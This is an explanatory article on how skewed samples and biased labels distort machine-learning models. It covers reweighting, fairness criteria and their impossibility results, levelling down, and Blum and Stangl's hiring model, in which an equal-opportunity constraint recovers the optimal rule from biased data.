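# Learning from biased training data: how skewed samples and labels shape AI systems, and what can correct them

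## How training data can misrepresent a population

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect records of past cases, such as loan applications and who repaid, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the recorded answers. The resulting model makes predictions about new people. Training data are biased when the records differ systematically from the people or outcomes in the cases where the model will be used. Such differences matter most when institutions use predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical test or release on bail.

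The phrase "biased data" covers faults that need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2021) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack detector misses more cases in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves its performance for women. Her co-worker trains a model on résumés and human ratings of them, notices that it seldom recommends women, and also collects more women's records. This doesn't help, because the raters had marked women down and the new ratings contain the same error.

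### Training as minimising average error

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It starts from a loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$, a number for how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers want a low expected loss over the target population, meaning the people on whom they will use the system. They cannot compute that quantity, which statisticians call the risk, so they average the loss over $n$ training examples instead:

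$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{target}}}[\ell(\theta, Z)], \qquad \hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, Z_i).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the $\theta$ with the smallest average training error, $\hat{R}$. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) explain in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* that a well-developed theory supports this step when the examples are an independent random sample from the target population. If the examples come from another distribution, $P_{\text{train}}$, then $\hat{R}$ converges to the error on that distribution instead of the error on the target population. More examples from $P_{\text{train}}$ make the estimate more precise but don't correct this mismatch.

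Suppose 90% of the data come from group A and 10% from group B, and a model is right for 95% of A and 60% of B. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. In a target population split evenly between the groups, its average accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 60% in both cases. A developer who checks only the average, on test records from the same source as the training data, will see 91.5%.

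The mixture also affects training. For example, an adjustment might raise accuracy by one percentage point in group A and lower it by eight in group B. Average accuracy on the training data would rise by a tenth of a point, so ERM would make the adjustment, even though average accuracy in the half-and-half population would fall by three and a half points.

### Where data and population come apart

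The most familiar fault is under-representation, where a group appears in the data less often than in the target population. This affects polygenic indexes, which predict a person's traits from many genetic variants at once. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* reports that people of non-European ancestry make up under 14% of participants in the studies behind such indexes. It cites earlier work in which indexes built on European samples lost about 37% of their accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% for East Asian ancestry and 78% for African ancestry. Under-representation may not fully explain such gaps. In a Cambridge lecture on learning from biased samples, Clémençon (2025) warned that unequal error rates can be due just as much to some prediction problems being inherently harder. Even a perfect random sample can contain few members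 of a small group. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example in *Representation Bias in Data* of a medical data set of adults, where pregnant people may make up only 5% of the population.

A group can also have many records in the training data but too few of one kind. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider hiring and admissions data in which qualified people from a disadvantaged group, the positive examples, are scarce because many of them had other options. The group's remaining examples are mostly negative, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) may learn to reject everyone in the group.

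Label bias occurs when people are included in the data but their labels are wrong in a consistent direction. A hiring manager who scores qualified applicants from one group too low produces biased labels, as do doctors who under-diagnose painful conditions in women.

Other labels are recorded accurately but are poor measures of what they stand for. Suresh and Guttag describe a company that uses the number of observed errors to measure the quality of factory work. If supervisors watch one site more closely than another, they will record more errors there even if the work is equally good. The fault is hard to find by checking the log because every entry is true.

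A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target population. Many chest X-ray collections include images taken after doctors had treated a collapsed lung with a drain, which is visible in the image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes how a network can learn to rely on the drain. The network will then be least reliable for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Routine testing tends to miss this because the test images usually come from the same collection and show the same drains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the more general point that average accuracy can fail to reveal shortcuts, and cites a pneumonia detector that relied on markings specific to each hospital.

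The last fault arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants bail, so the outcome for everyone else is missing, as Steging and Zbiegień (2026) stress in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*. Labels that depend on earlier decisions in this way are called selective labels, and they also arise in lending and admissions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the tempting response of training only on the people who were accepted. The data then exclude rejected applicants, although the system will have to judge people like them.

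Deleting the column that records race or sex does not fix these problems, because other inputs, such as a first name on a résumé or a browsing history, act as proxies that indirectly reveal group membership. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure the strength of the proxies by training a second model to predict the group from the remaining features. More accurate predictions indicate stronger proxies.

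### Reweighting and its limits

If the trouble is a wrong mixture, an obvious repair is to count some examples more than others. Reweighting gives an example with features $x$ and label $y$ the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}.$$

A weight of 5 means that such cases are five times as common in the target population as in the training data. When the loss of each example is multiplied by its weight, the training distribution cancels:

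$$\sum_{x,y} P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\, w(x,y)\, \ell(\theta;x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{target}}(x,y)\, \ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The right-hand side is the risk that developers wanted to estimate. In the example above, group A gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and group B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracy on the lopsided data is then 77.5%, the same as the accuracy on the half-and-half population.

Using group weights like these means assuming that the group members in the data are typical of the whole group. Calculating the weights also requires each group's true share of the population, which the training data cannot supply. Vogel and colleagues take it from outside knowledge of the target population, and Clémençon told his Cambridge audience that there is "no free lunch" here, though some later methods need only a bound on how uneven the selection was. Label bias is harder to correct because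 the formula requires the distribution of the true labels, and developers who knew that would have little need for a correction. Weighting women's résumés five times as heavily while keeping the biased ratings also gives the raters' errors five times the weight.

The formula fails where the training data contain no examples. A hospital that treats only adults has no records of children, and weighting the adult records differently cannot make up for that. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, state the condition in terms of support, the set of feature-and-label combinations that have a non-zero probability. If the support of the training data covers that of the target population, the weighted average equals the true risk for every model. If it does not, the weighted average leaves out the missing cases,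 so for any loss that is always positive it is too low for every model.

A gap in the training data need not ruin the result, as a demonstration with a two-by-two grid of squares shows. The task is to separate red points from blue ones, and the training data fill only the two left-hand squares. Reweighting did well on the whole grid in one arrangement of the colours but failed completely in another, and a developer could not have determined from the left-hand squares which arrangement was the real one. Adding a few examples from the missing region to the training set worked in both arrangements, with a single extra point per square in the demonstration.

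Very thin coverage causes a milder form of the same trouble. Suppose group B supplies ten records out of 10,000 and makes up half the target population. Each of the ten gets a weight of 500, and together they carry half of the total, so one odd case can shift the whole model. In the bound that Vogel and colleagues prove on the extra error, one term grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) describes the extreme, in which the ratio has no upper limit and the variance of the estimate can be infinite. A common remedy, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) adopts, is to mix some of the target distribution into the denominator:

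$$w_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{\alpha P_{\text{target}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}.$$

No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each of the ten records would count a little under 10 times instead of 500 times. This makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the training mixture.

### What "beneficial across groups" can mean

All of this assumes that a system should imitate the target population as it is, but sometimes it should not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as a case of historical bias, in which the data accurately record an unjust world. Adjusting the sample cannot fix this kind of fault, and somebody has to decide what the system is for.

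"Beneficial across groups" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean the lowest possible error on the true population given the available features. The rule that achieves this is called the Bayes-optimal classifier, and Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint recovers it from biased data under certain conditions. The phrase can also mean equal error rates between groups, or a minimum level of performance for every group.

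These goals can lead a developer to choose different models. In a hypothetical example, a developer is choosing among three models for a target population that is 90% group A and 10% group B.

| Model | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Y | 90% | 75% | 88.5% |
| Z | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Model X has the lowest error. Model Z has equal errors. If the floor is 75%, only model Y passes.

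Accuracy counts wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one as equal errors, though they harm different people. Most formal criteria therefore apply to particular kinds of decision. In the table below, $Y = 1$ means that a person would repay, $\hat{Y} = 1$ means that the lender approves the loan, $S$ is the model's score, and $G$ is the person's group.

| Criterion | Must be equal in every group | In a lending system |
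|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$ | Every group gets loans at the same rate |
| Equal opportunity | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G)$ | People who would repay get loans at the same rate |
| Equalized odds | $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G)$ for $y=1$ and $y=0$ | The same, and people who would default also get loans at the same rate |
| Calibration | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, G)$ for each score $s$ | A given score means the same chance of repayment |

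In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, which in lending requires equal approval rates across groups. They objected that a lender could meet this requirement while choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another. They also objected that when repayment rates differ between groups, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail demographic parity, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity.

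Equal opportunity depends on $Y$, the true outcome. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, or exist only for people whom the lender approved, a system can appear to satisfy equal opportunity while violating it. Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that an auditor can check without knowing anyone's true outcome, which is an advantage where label bias is the main worry.

### Why the criteria conflict

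In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both statements were correct, and two papers that first appeared that year explain how they are compatible.

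Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can have three fairness properties at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group turns out positive. The first property, a strict form of calibration, requires that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same of people who turn out negative.

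The argument is short. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $u$ the average score of its negatives and $v$ that of its positives. Calibration forces the average score of the whole group to equal $p$, so

$$(1-p)\,u + p\,v = p, \quad\text{or}\quad u = p\,(1 + u - v).$$

The balance conditions make $u$ and $v$ the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of $p$, the equation can hold for both only when $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so that every negative scores zero and every positive scores one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

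Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a parallel result for yes-or-no classifications. Let PPV be the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Counting the people in each category gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

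If an imperfect tool has the same PPV for two groups, a property known as predictive parity, it cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both when their base rates differ. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 65% and a false negative rate of 30%, figures chosen for illustration, the false positive rates would be 39% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. Other shared values would change these two percentages, but their ratio would stay at about 1.6.

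Neither theorem shows which property to give up. Both also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is an important limitation in criminal justice. Blum and Stangl point to evidence that arrest rates for some offences differ widely between groups that commit them at similar rates. Where this happens, some of the difference in base rates is label bias, and the conflict between the criteria results partly from biased records.

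### Equality by making the better-served group worse off

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods make groups more equal by making some people worse off, which they call levelling down. In the extreme case, a lender who refuses everybody satisfies equalized odds perfectly, though real systems seldom go that far. Their example is an imaginary lung-cancer screening model that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Developers can first move doubtful Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. A method that requires equality will close the gap by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", so that more of their cancers go unnoticed without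 any benefit to Black patients.

This happens because most developers look for the most accurate model that meets the fairness criterion, and reversing the decisions the model was least sure about loses the least accuracy. Both groups contain such cases, so the best solution usually raises one group and lowers the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this when they ran the standard tutorial code of two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. They also cite a study of computer-vision methods, most of which improved equal opportunity by detecting fewer true cases in every group. A report that gives only the gap between groups does not show these losses. By that measure, model Z in the earlier table beats model Y, although Y is more accurate for both A and B.

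Later work has found the effect outside tutorials. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as housing, to even out who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs and showed the advertisements to fewer people. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows that an audit can record a real gain in fairness while the model gets worse for everyone, and traces this to adjusting decision thresholds. Counting such cases requires caution, because in the same study pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed produced hidden regressions 55% of the time.

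Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the demand for equality with minimum rate constraints. Developers set a level that every group must reach, such as detection of 80% of future cancers, and then choose the most accurate model that meets it. This gives them no incentive to worsen results for a group already above the minimum. Somebody still has to choose the level, and the available data may not allow every group to reach it. If a health service can scan only a fixed number of people, an extra scan for one group also means one fewer for another. The objection does not apply to a loss that makes another group's gain possible.

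## A hiring model in which correction provably works

The concern about levelling down assumes that the data accurately show what each group loses. A fairness constraint narrows the choice of models, so a constrained model can never be more accurate on the training data than the unconstrained one. But if those data are wrong, the unconstrained model has partly learned their errors, and a constraint may bring it closer to the truth. Blum and Stangl built a simple model of hiring in which this happens. They proved that, under certain conditions, an employer who cares only about accuracy does best by imposing equal opportunity.

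### The model

Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group B, and B makes up a share $r$ of the population. Each group has its own best rule, $h^*_A$ or $h^*_B$, which accepts strong applications and rejects weak ones. The pair $h^*$ is the Bayes-optimal classifier the employer wants to find. The two rules may differ, because if one rule suited both groups, the employer could learn it from group A alone and ignore the biased records. Each rule accepts the same share $p$ of its group.

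Even the best rule is wrong about an applicant with probability $\eta$, which is below one half. A share $\eta$ of strong applicants are therefore unqualified, and the same share of weak applicants are qualified. These exceptions occur at random and equally often in both groups, so both groups have the same base rate of qualified members, $p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta$.

Group A's records are accurate. Bias enters group B's records in two steps:

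1. People go missing. A qualified member of B stays in the data with probability $\beta_{POS}$, and an unqualified member with probability $\beta_{NEG}$.
2. Labels go wrong. Each qualified member who remains gets the label "unqualified" with probability $\nu$.

Both steps depend only on a person's group and true label. A qualified member of B is therefore equally likely to be dropped from the data whether their application is strong or weak, and most of what follows relies on that assumption. The model also assumes unlimited data, so chance variation between samples plays no part.

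### How ordinary training fails

In a hypothetical pool of 7,200 applicants, a quarter are in group B, $p = 1/2$ and $\eta = 1/3$. Only a third of B's qualified members reach the data ($\beta_{POS} = 1/3$), while all of its unqualified members do, and every label is correct.

| Applicants | Truly qualified | Truly unqualified | Qualified in the data | Unqualified in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
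| A, strong | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 | 900 |
| A, weak | 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,800 |
| B, strong | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| B, weak | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Of B's 900 strong applicants, 600 were qualified and 300 were not. The biased data include only 200 of the qualified but all 300 of the unqualified, so rejecting B's strong applicants produces fewer errors on the data than accepting them. ERM therefore rejects everyone in B, which cuts accuracy for B on the true population from 67% to 50%.

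ERM treats B's strong applicants correctly as long as $\beta_{POS}(1-\eta)$ exceeds $\eta$, which here means that the data keep more than half of B's qualified members. Below that threshold, it rejects the whole group at once. Without noise ($\eta = 0$), missing people would do no harm in this model, because every strong applicant left in the data would still be qualified. Wrong labels can do harm even without noise, once the labellers mark more than half of B's qualified members as unqualified.

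### The theorem

Training under equal opportunity means choosing the rules with the lowest error among those that accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. The employer has only the biased data, so both the error and the constraint refer to those data. Blum and Stangl's main theorem states that this procedure returns $h^*$ if two inequalities hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{NEG}\big] > 0,$$

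$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG} - \eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

The term $1-2\eta$ is the share of A's strong applicants who are qualified minus the share who are unqualified. The bracket in the upper inequality is the corresponding difference for B's strong applicants after the bias has acted, and it is negative when ERM would reject them. The upper inequality therefore requires A's sound evidence to outweigh B's misleading evidence. The lower inequality makes the same comparison for weak applicants and rules out the opposite mistake of accepting everybody.

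In the example, the upper expression is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × (2/9 − 3/9), or about 0.22, and the lower one is about 0.39. Both are positive, so equal opportunity recovers the best rule from data that led ERM to reject all of B.

The conditions can hold despite heavy bias when B is small, because A then supplies most of the evidence. If B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below 1/3, they hold for any loss of people and any rate of mislabelling, as long as neither is total. If B is at most a third, $\eta$ must be below 1/4 for the same to be true.

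When the upper inequality fails, the constrained procedure does worse than ERM. For example, if the groups are equal in size, $\eta$ is 0.4 and nine in ten of B's qualified members are missing, the expression comes to −0.07. The constrained procedure then rejects everyone in both groups, while ERM would have rejected only B.

### Why it works

The proof first shows that $h^*$ still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Deletion removes B's qualified members at the same rate among strong and weak applicants, so the share of strong applicants among those who remain doesn't change. In the example, 200 of the 300 qualified people left in B are strong applicants. This share, two thirds, is the same as before the deletion and the same as in group A. Random mislabelling doesn't change it either.

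In any other pair of rules that meets the constraint, a rule can differ from $h^*$ by rejecting some strong applicants, accepting some weak ones, or both. If it does both, the employer can improve it by swapping some of the accepted weak applicants for just enough rejected strong ones to keep the number of accepted qualified people fixed. Qualified people are more common among the strong, so replacing $\Delta$ weak applicants takes only $\Delta\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ strong ones. The employer then accepts fewer unqualified people, and the error falls even when measured on the biased data. Repeating the swap leaves rules that differ from $h^*$ in only one of the two ways, and equal opportunity then requires both groups' rules to differ in the same way and by the same amount.

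The error of these remaining rules changes linearly as the departure grows, so it must be lowest at $h^*$, at rejecting everyone, or at accepting everyone. Of these three, $h^*$ has the lowest error exactly when the two inequalities hold. In the example, the three rules make 2,200, 3,000 and 3,600 errors on the biased data. Without the constraint, ERM would choose a rule that makes only 2,100 errors by treating A correctly and rejecting all of B. Equal opportunity excludes that rule because it accepts two thirds of A's qualified members and none of B's.

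### Different biases need different corrections

Blum and Stangl applied the same test to other interventions. In this table, "missing people" means that qualified members of B are missing, and each "yes" for a fairness constraint holds only if inequalities like those above are satisfied.

| Intervention | Missing people | Wrong labels | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
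| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because it also requires equal acceptance rates for each group's unqualified members. Suppose nobody is missing from the example, but half of B's qualified members are labelled unqualified. The data then list 1,350 unqualified people in B, of whom 600, or 44%, have strong applications, compared with 33% in A. The best rule therefore seems to favour unqualified people from B, so the constraint excludes it.

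Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data, even without noise. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified members are missing, the best rule accepts a third of B's remaining members and half of A's. To equalise those rates, the employer has to accept unqualified people from B or turn away qualified people from A. Calibration also fails. In the running example, 67% of the people the best rule, $h^*$, accepts from A are qualified, against 40% in B's surviving records, so $h^*$ looks miscalibrated. In the published version of their paper, Blum and Stangl show that imposing calibration can amplify this kind of bias and do worse than plain ERM.

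Reweighting means counting B's qualified members more heavily until they make up the same share of B as qualified people do of A. In the running example the weight is 3, which turns the 200 strong qualified applicants back into 600. The method also works on wrong labels. If half of B's qualified members are mislabelled, the weight is again 3, and the reweighted counts are 900 qualified to 600 unqualified among strong applicants and 450 to 750 among weak ones. These proportions are wrong, but the majority in each group is correct, and the classifier depends only on the majority. Weighting every record from B more heavily would not achieve this.

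Reweighting can fail when the two biases combine. Let $\eta = 0$ and $p = 1/4$, so that 600 of 2,400 people in B are qualified. Suppose the data omit two thirds of the unqualified ($\beta_{NEG} = 1/3$) and none of the qualified ($\beta_{POS} = 1$), and half of the qualified get the wrong label ($\nu = 1/2$). The data then contain 1,200 people from B, 300 of them labelled "qualified". That is one quarter, the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But B's strong applicants are now split evenly, with 300 under each label, so the best rule and rejecting all of B have the same training error, and ERM can return either. With slightly more mislabelling, rejecting all of B has the lower error. Equal opportunity still recovers $h^*$ in this case.

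Reweighting also requires the employer to know which type of bias is in the data, because the correct formula depends on it. Equal opportunity works without the employer knowing the type or size of the bias, provided the conditions hold.

### Less uniform noise

Blum and Stangl's proof needs every strong applicant to have the same chance of being qualified, which no real applicant pool would satisfy. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax this by following what the bias does to each person's chance. Let $q(x)$ be the true probability that a member of B with features $x$ is qualified, and $\tilde q(x)$ the probability that the biased data suggest. Then

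$$\tilde q(x) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,q(x)}{(1-c)\,q(x) + c}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_{NEG}}{\beta_{POS}}.$$

In the running example $c$ is 3, so the chance for B's strong applicants falls from 67% to 40% and the chance for weak ones from 33% to 14%. Both figures are too low, but strong applicants still rank above weak ones. The formula, a linear fractional transformation, preserves this order whatever the rates of loss and mislabelling. ERM fails because it applies a 50% cut-off to both groups. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity uses a separate cut-off for each group, and any cut-off for B between 14% and 40% recovers the best rule.

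Sharma and Deshpande use this method to prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary from person to person but must stay below a ceiling $\delta < 1/2$. For example, one strong applicant might be 95% likely to be qualified and another 70%. The inequalities still guarantee recovery, with $\delta$ in place of $\eta$, if the groups have equal base rates.

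Massart noise assumes that nobody has close to a 50% chance. Some real applicants do, so Sharma and Deshpande next consider a classifier that may abstain, with a penalty of $\delta$ per case. The best such classifier abstains whenever the chance lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.3$, it abstains on everyone between 30% and 70%, perhaps referring them to a human reviewer. If it satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, then, under the same inequalities, training with equal opportunity on the biased data gives the same answers on all those cases, whatever the distribution of applicants. The guarantee doesn't cover the people on whom the classifier abstains. A smaller $\delta$ makes the inequalities easier to meet but leaves more people undecided.

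Another theorem covers employers who can choose only from a restricted class of rules. It requires that the best rule in the class stay best under small distortions of the data, of size $\epsilon$, and that the retention rates for qualified and unqualified people differ by no more than a fraction $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the theorem still applies when nearly all of B is missing, if qualified and unqualified members are lost at the same rate. It does not apply to the running example, where B's unqualified members are three times as likely to reach the data as its qualified ones.

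Their result on demographic parity is harder to accept. They give conditions under which parity also recovers the best rule, but Blum and Stangl's counterexample, in which half the qualified members are missing, appears to meet those conditions. The proof assumes that a rule's acceptance rate in B is the same on the biased data as on the original data. This holds for mislabelling, which removes nobody, but the rate changes when people are missing. The result seems sound for mislabelling alone, and it contradicts Blum and Stangl's view that parity is inadequate there too. When nobody is missing, the condition for parity reduces to the same inequality as the one for equal opportunity: $1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta)$.

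### Recovery with limited data

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested the theory on finite samples in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. Their software generates data with known true labels, adds a chosen bias to the training half and leaves the test half clean. For this experiment, they simulated applicants with three features, put 20% of them in group B, set $\eta$ at 0.4 and deleted varying shares of B's qualified members. They then trained a logistic regression with seven parameters, with and without an equalized odds constraint, 50 times at each setting. In theory, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity when people are missing from the data.

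Their measure of success was fidelity, the share of test cases on which the trained model agreed with the Bayes-optimal classifier. Averaged over all levels of deletion, the constrained model scored as follows:

| Training examples | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.837 |
| 3,000 | 0.942 |
| 30,000 | 0.982 |

The theory predicts 1 in every row, but with 300 examples and 90% of B's qualified members deleted, the model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of group B. About 60 of the 300 examples come from B, and about 30 of those people are qualified. Deletion leaves three of them from which to estimate how B's qualified members fare. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better whenever 20% or less of B's qualified members were missing. An employer with a modest amount of mildly biased data could therefore lose accuracy by applying the correction.

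Akpinar and colleagues also broke the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples. Unequal base rates lowered fidelity the most. When the best rule accepted 80% of A but 50% of B, fidelity in B fell to 0.423, worse than tossing a coin. That rule accepts 86% of A's qualified members and 60% of B's, so it violates the constraint even before bias is added to the data. Deleting 99% of group B regardless of label lowered fidelity in B to 0.694, mainly because so little data remained. Removing one of the three features for B's members had little effect until it was missing for all of them, when average fidelity fell to 0.635.

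The constrained model also failed to recover from wrong labels. This result agrees with Blum and Stangl's finding that equalized odds cannot correct wrong labels, but it does not test their claim about equal opportunity.

### Bias that does not strike at random

The theorem can hold even when nearly all of B's qualified members are missing, because the loss is random within that set. That randomness is doubtful in Blum and Stangl's story about hiring. If qualified people are missing because they had other options, those with the strongest applications probably had the most options. Suppose the data again contain 300 of B's 900 qualified members, but now 100 have strong applications and 200 have weak ones, instead of 200 strong and 100 weak. The best rule now appears to accept 33% of B's qualified members and 67% of A's, so equal opportunity rules it out, even though the same number of people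 are missing as before.

The opposite extreme from random bias is malicious noise, in which an adversary who knows the learning algorithm controls a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples and may replace them with anything. Ordinary training then loses accuracy roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021), Konstantinov and Lampert showed that fairness constraints can make the damage much worse. When one group is much smaller than the other and the learner has to pick a rule from a fixed class, the loss under demographic parity or equal opportunity can stay large no matter how small $\alpha$ is.

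The weak point is the small group. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculate that corruption can shift a rule's apparent acceptance rate in a group with population share $g$ by up to

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)g+\alpha}.$$

By corrupting 1% of the data, an adversary can shift a group's measured rates by about 2 percentage points if the group makes up half the population, and by 17 points if it makes up 5%. This can make a fair rule look unfair and lead the learner to discard it. The proposed remedy is to replace the classifier's decision with a weighted coin toss for a chosen share of people, so that the learner can adjust a group's rates without abandoning a good rule.

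How well this works depends on the constraint. Under demographic parity, the loss in accuracy is proportional to $\alpha$, as it would be with no constraint. Under equal opportunity, it grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and Blum and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better. Ignoring constant factors, 1% corruption would lower accuracy by about one percentage point under parity and ten under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, the loss in some cases stays large whatever the learner does. Parity does best of the three here, but it is the constraint that fails most easily when the bias is a random loss of qualified people. An employer would therefore have to know how the bias arose before choosing a constraint. Most real bias probably lies between random loss and sabotage, and Blum and colleagues suggest studying an adversary of intermediate strength.

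A more recent paper, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), shows that ERM is the best deterministic method under malicious noise, but that a randomised learner can beat it, though only by going beyond mixing rules from the original class. The paper links its techniques to definitions from the fairness literature, but its main results concern overall error, not the treatment of groups.

### Two worlds with the same data

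Every correction so far relies on the groups having equal base rates, and the training data cannot confirm that they do. Suppose that an employer's file on group B contains 1,500 people, of whom a third are qualified:

| Group B | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 300 | 400 |
| Weak applications | 200 | 600 |

In one possible world, B has 2,000 applicants and half of them are qualified, as in group A, but half of the qualified ones are missing from the file. Restoring them gives 600 qualified and 400 unqualified people among the strong applicants, and 400 qualified and 600 unqualified among the weak. In another possible world, the file is complete and B's true base rate is one third.

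| Rule for group B | True accuracy if half the qualified are missing | True accuracy if the file is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants | 60% | 60% |
| Reject everyone | 50% | 67% |

Suppose group A has 6,000 applicants, half of them strong, and that 60% of the strong and 40% of the weak are qualified. Both of Blum and Stangl's inequalities hold, so training with equal opportunity accepts B's strong applicants, while ERM rejects all of B. Each method is trained on the same file in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both and is right in only one. An employer in the world with the complete file might still prefer equal opportunity, because it gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of being accepted. In that world, equal opportunity would reduce accuracy for the sake of fairness instead of recovering accuracy.

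Collecting more records of the same kind or testing on held-out ones would not settle the matter, because rejecting everyone in B scores better on such records in either world. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. When they tested on biased data, one intervention seemed to improve the model as they injected more bias, but on clean data it brought no significant improvement.

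However, the data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, specify how bias distorts it, and work out what the distorted data must look like. In one version, people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. If people then go missing from the data at rates that depend only on group and label, the ratio of B's recorded odds of being qualified to A's must be the same for every kind of applicant. Data in which B's odds were half of A's for strong applicants but equal to A's for weak ones would contradict that explanation.

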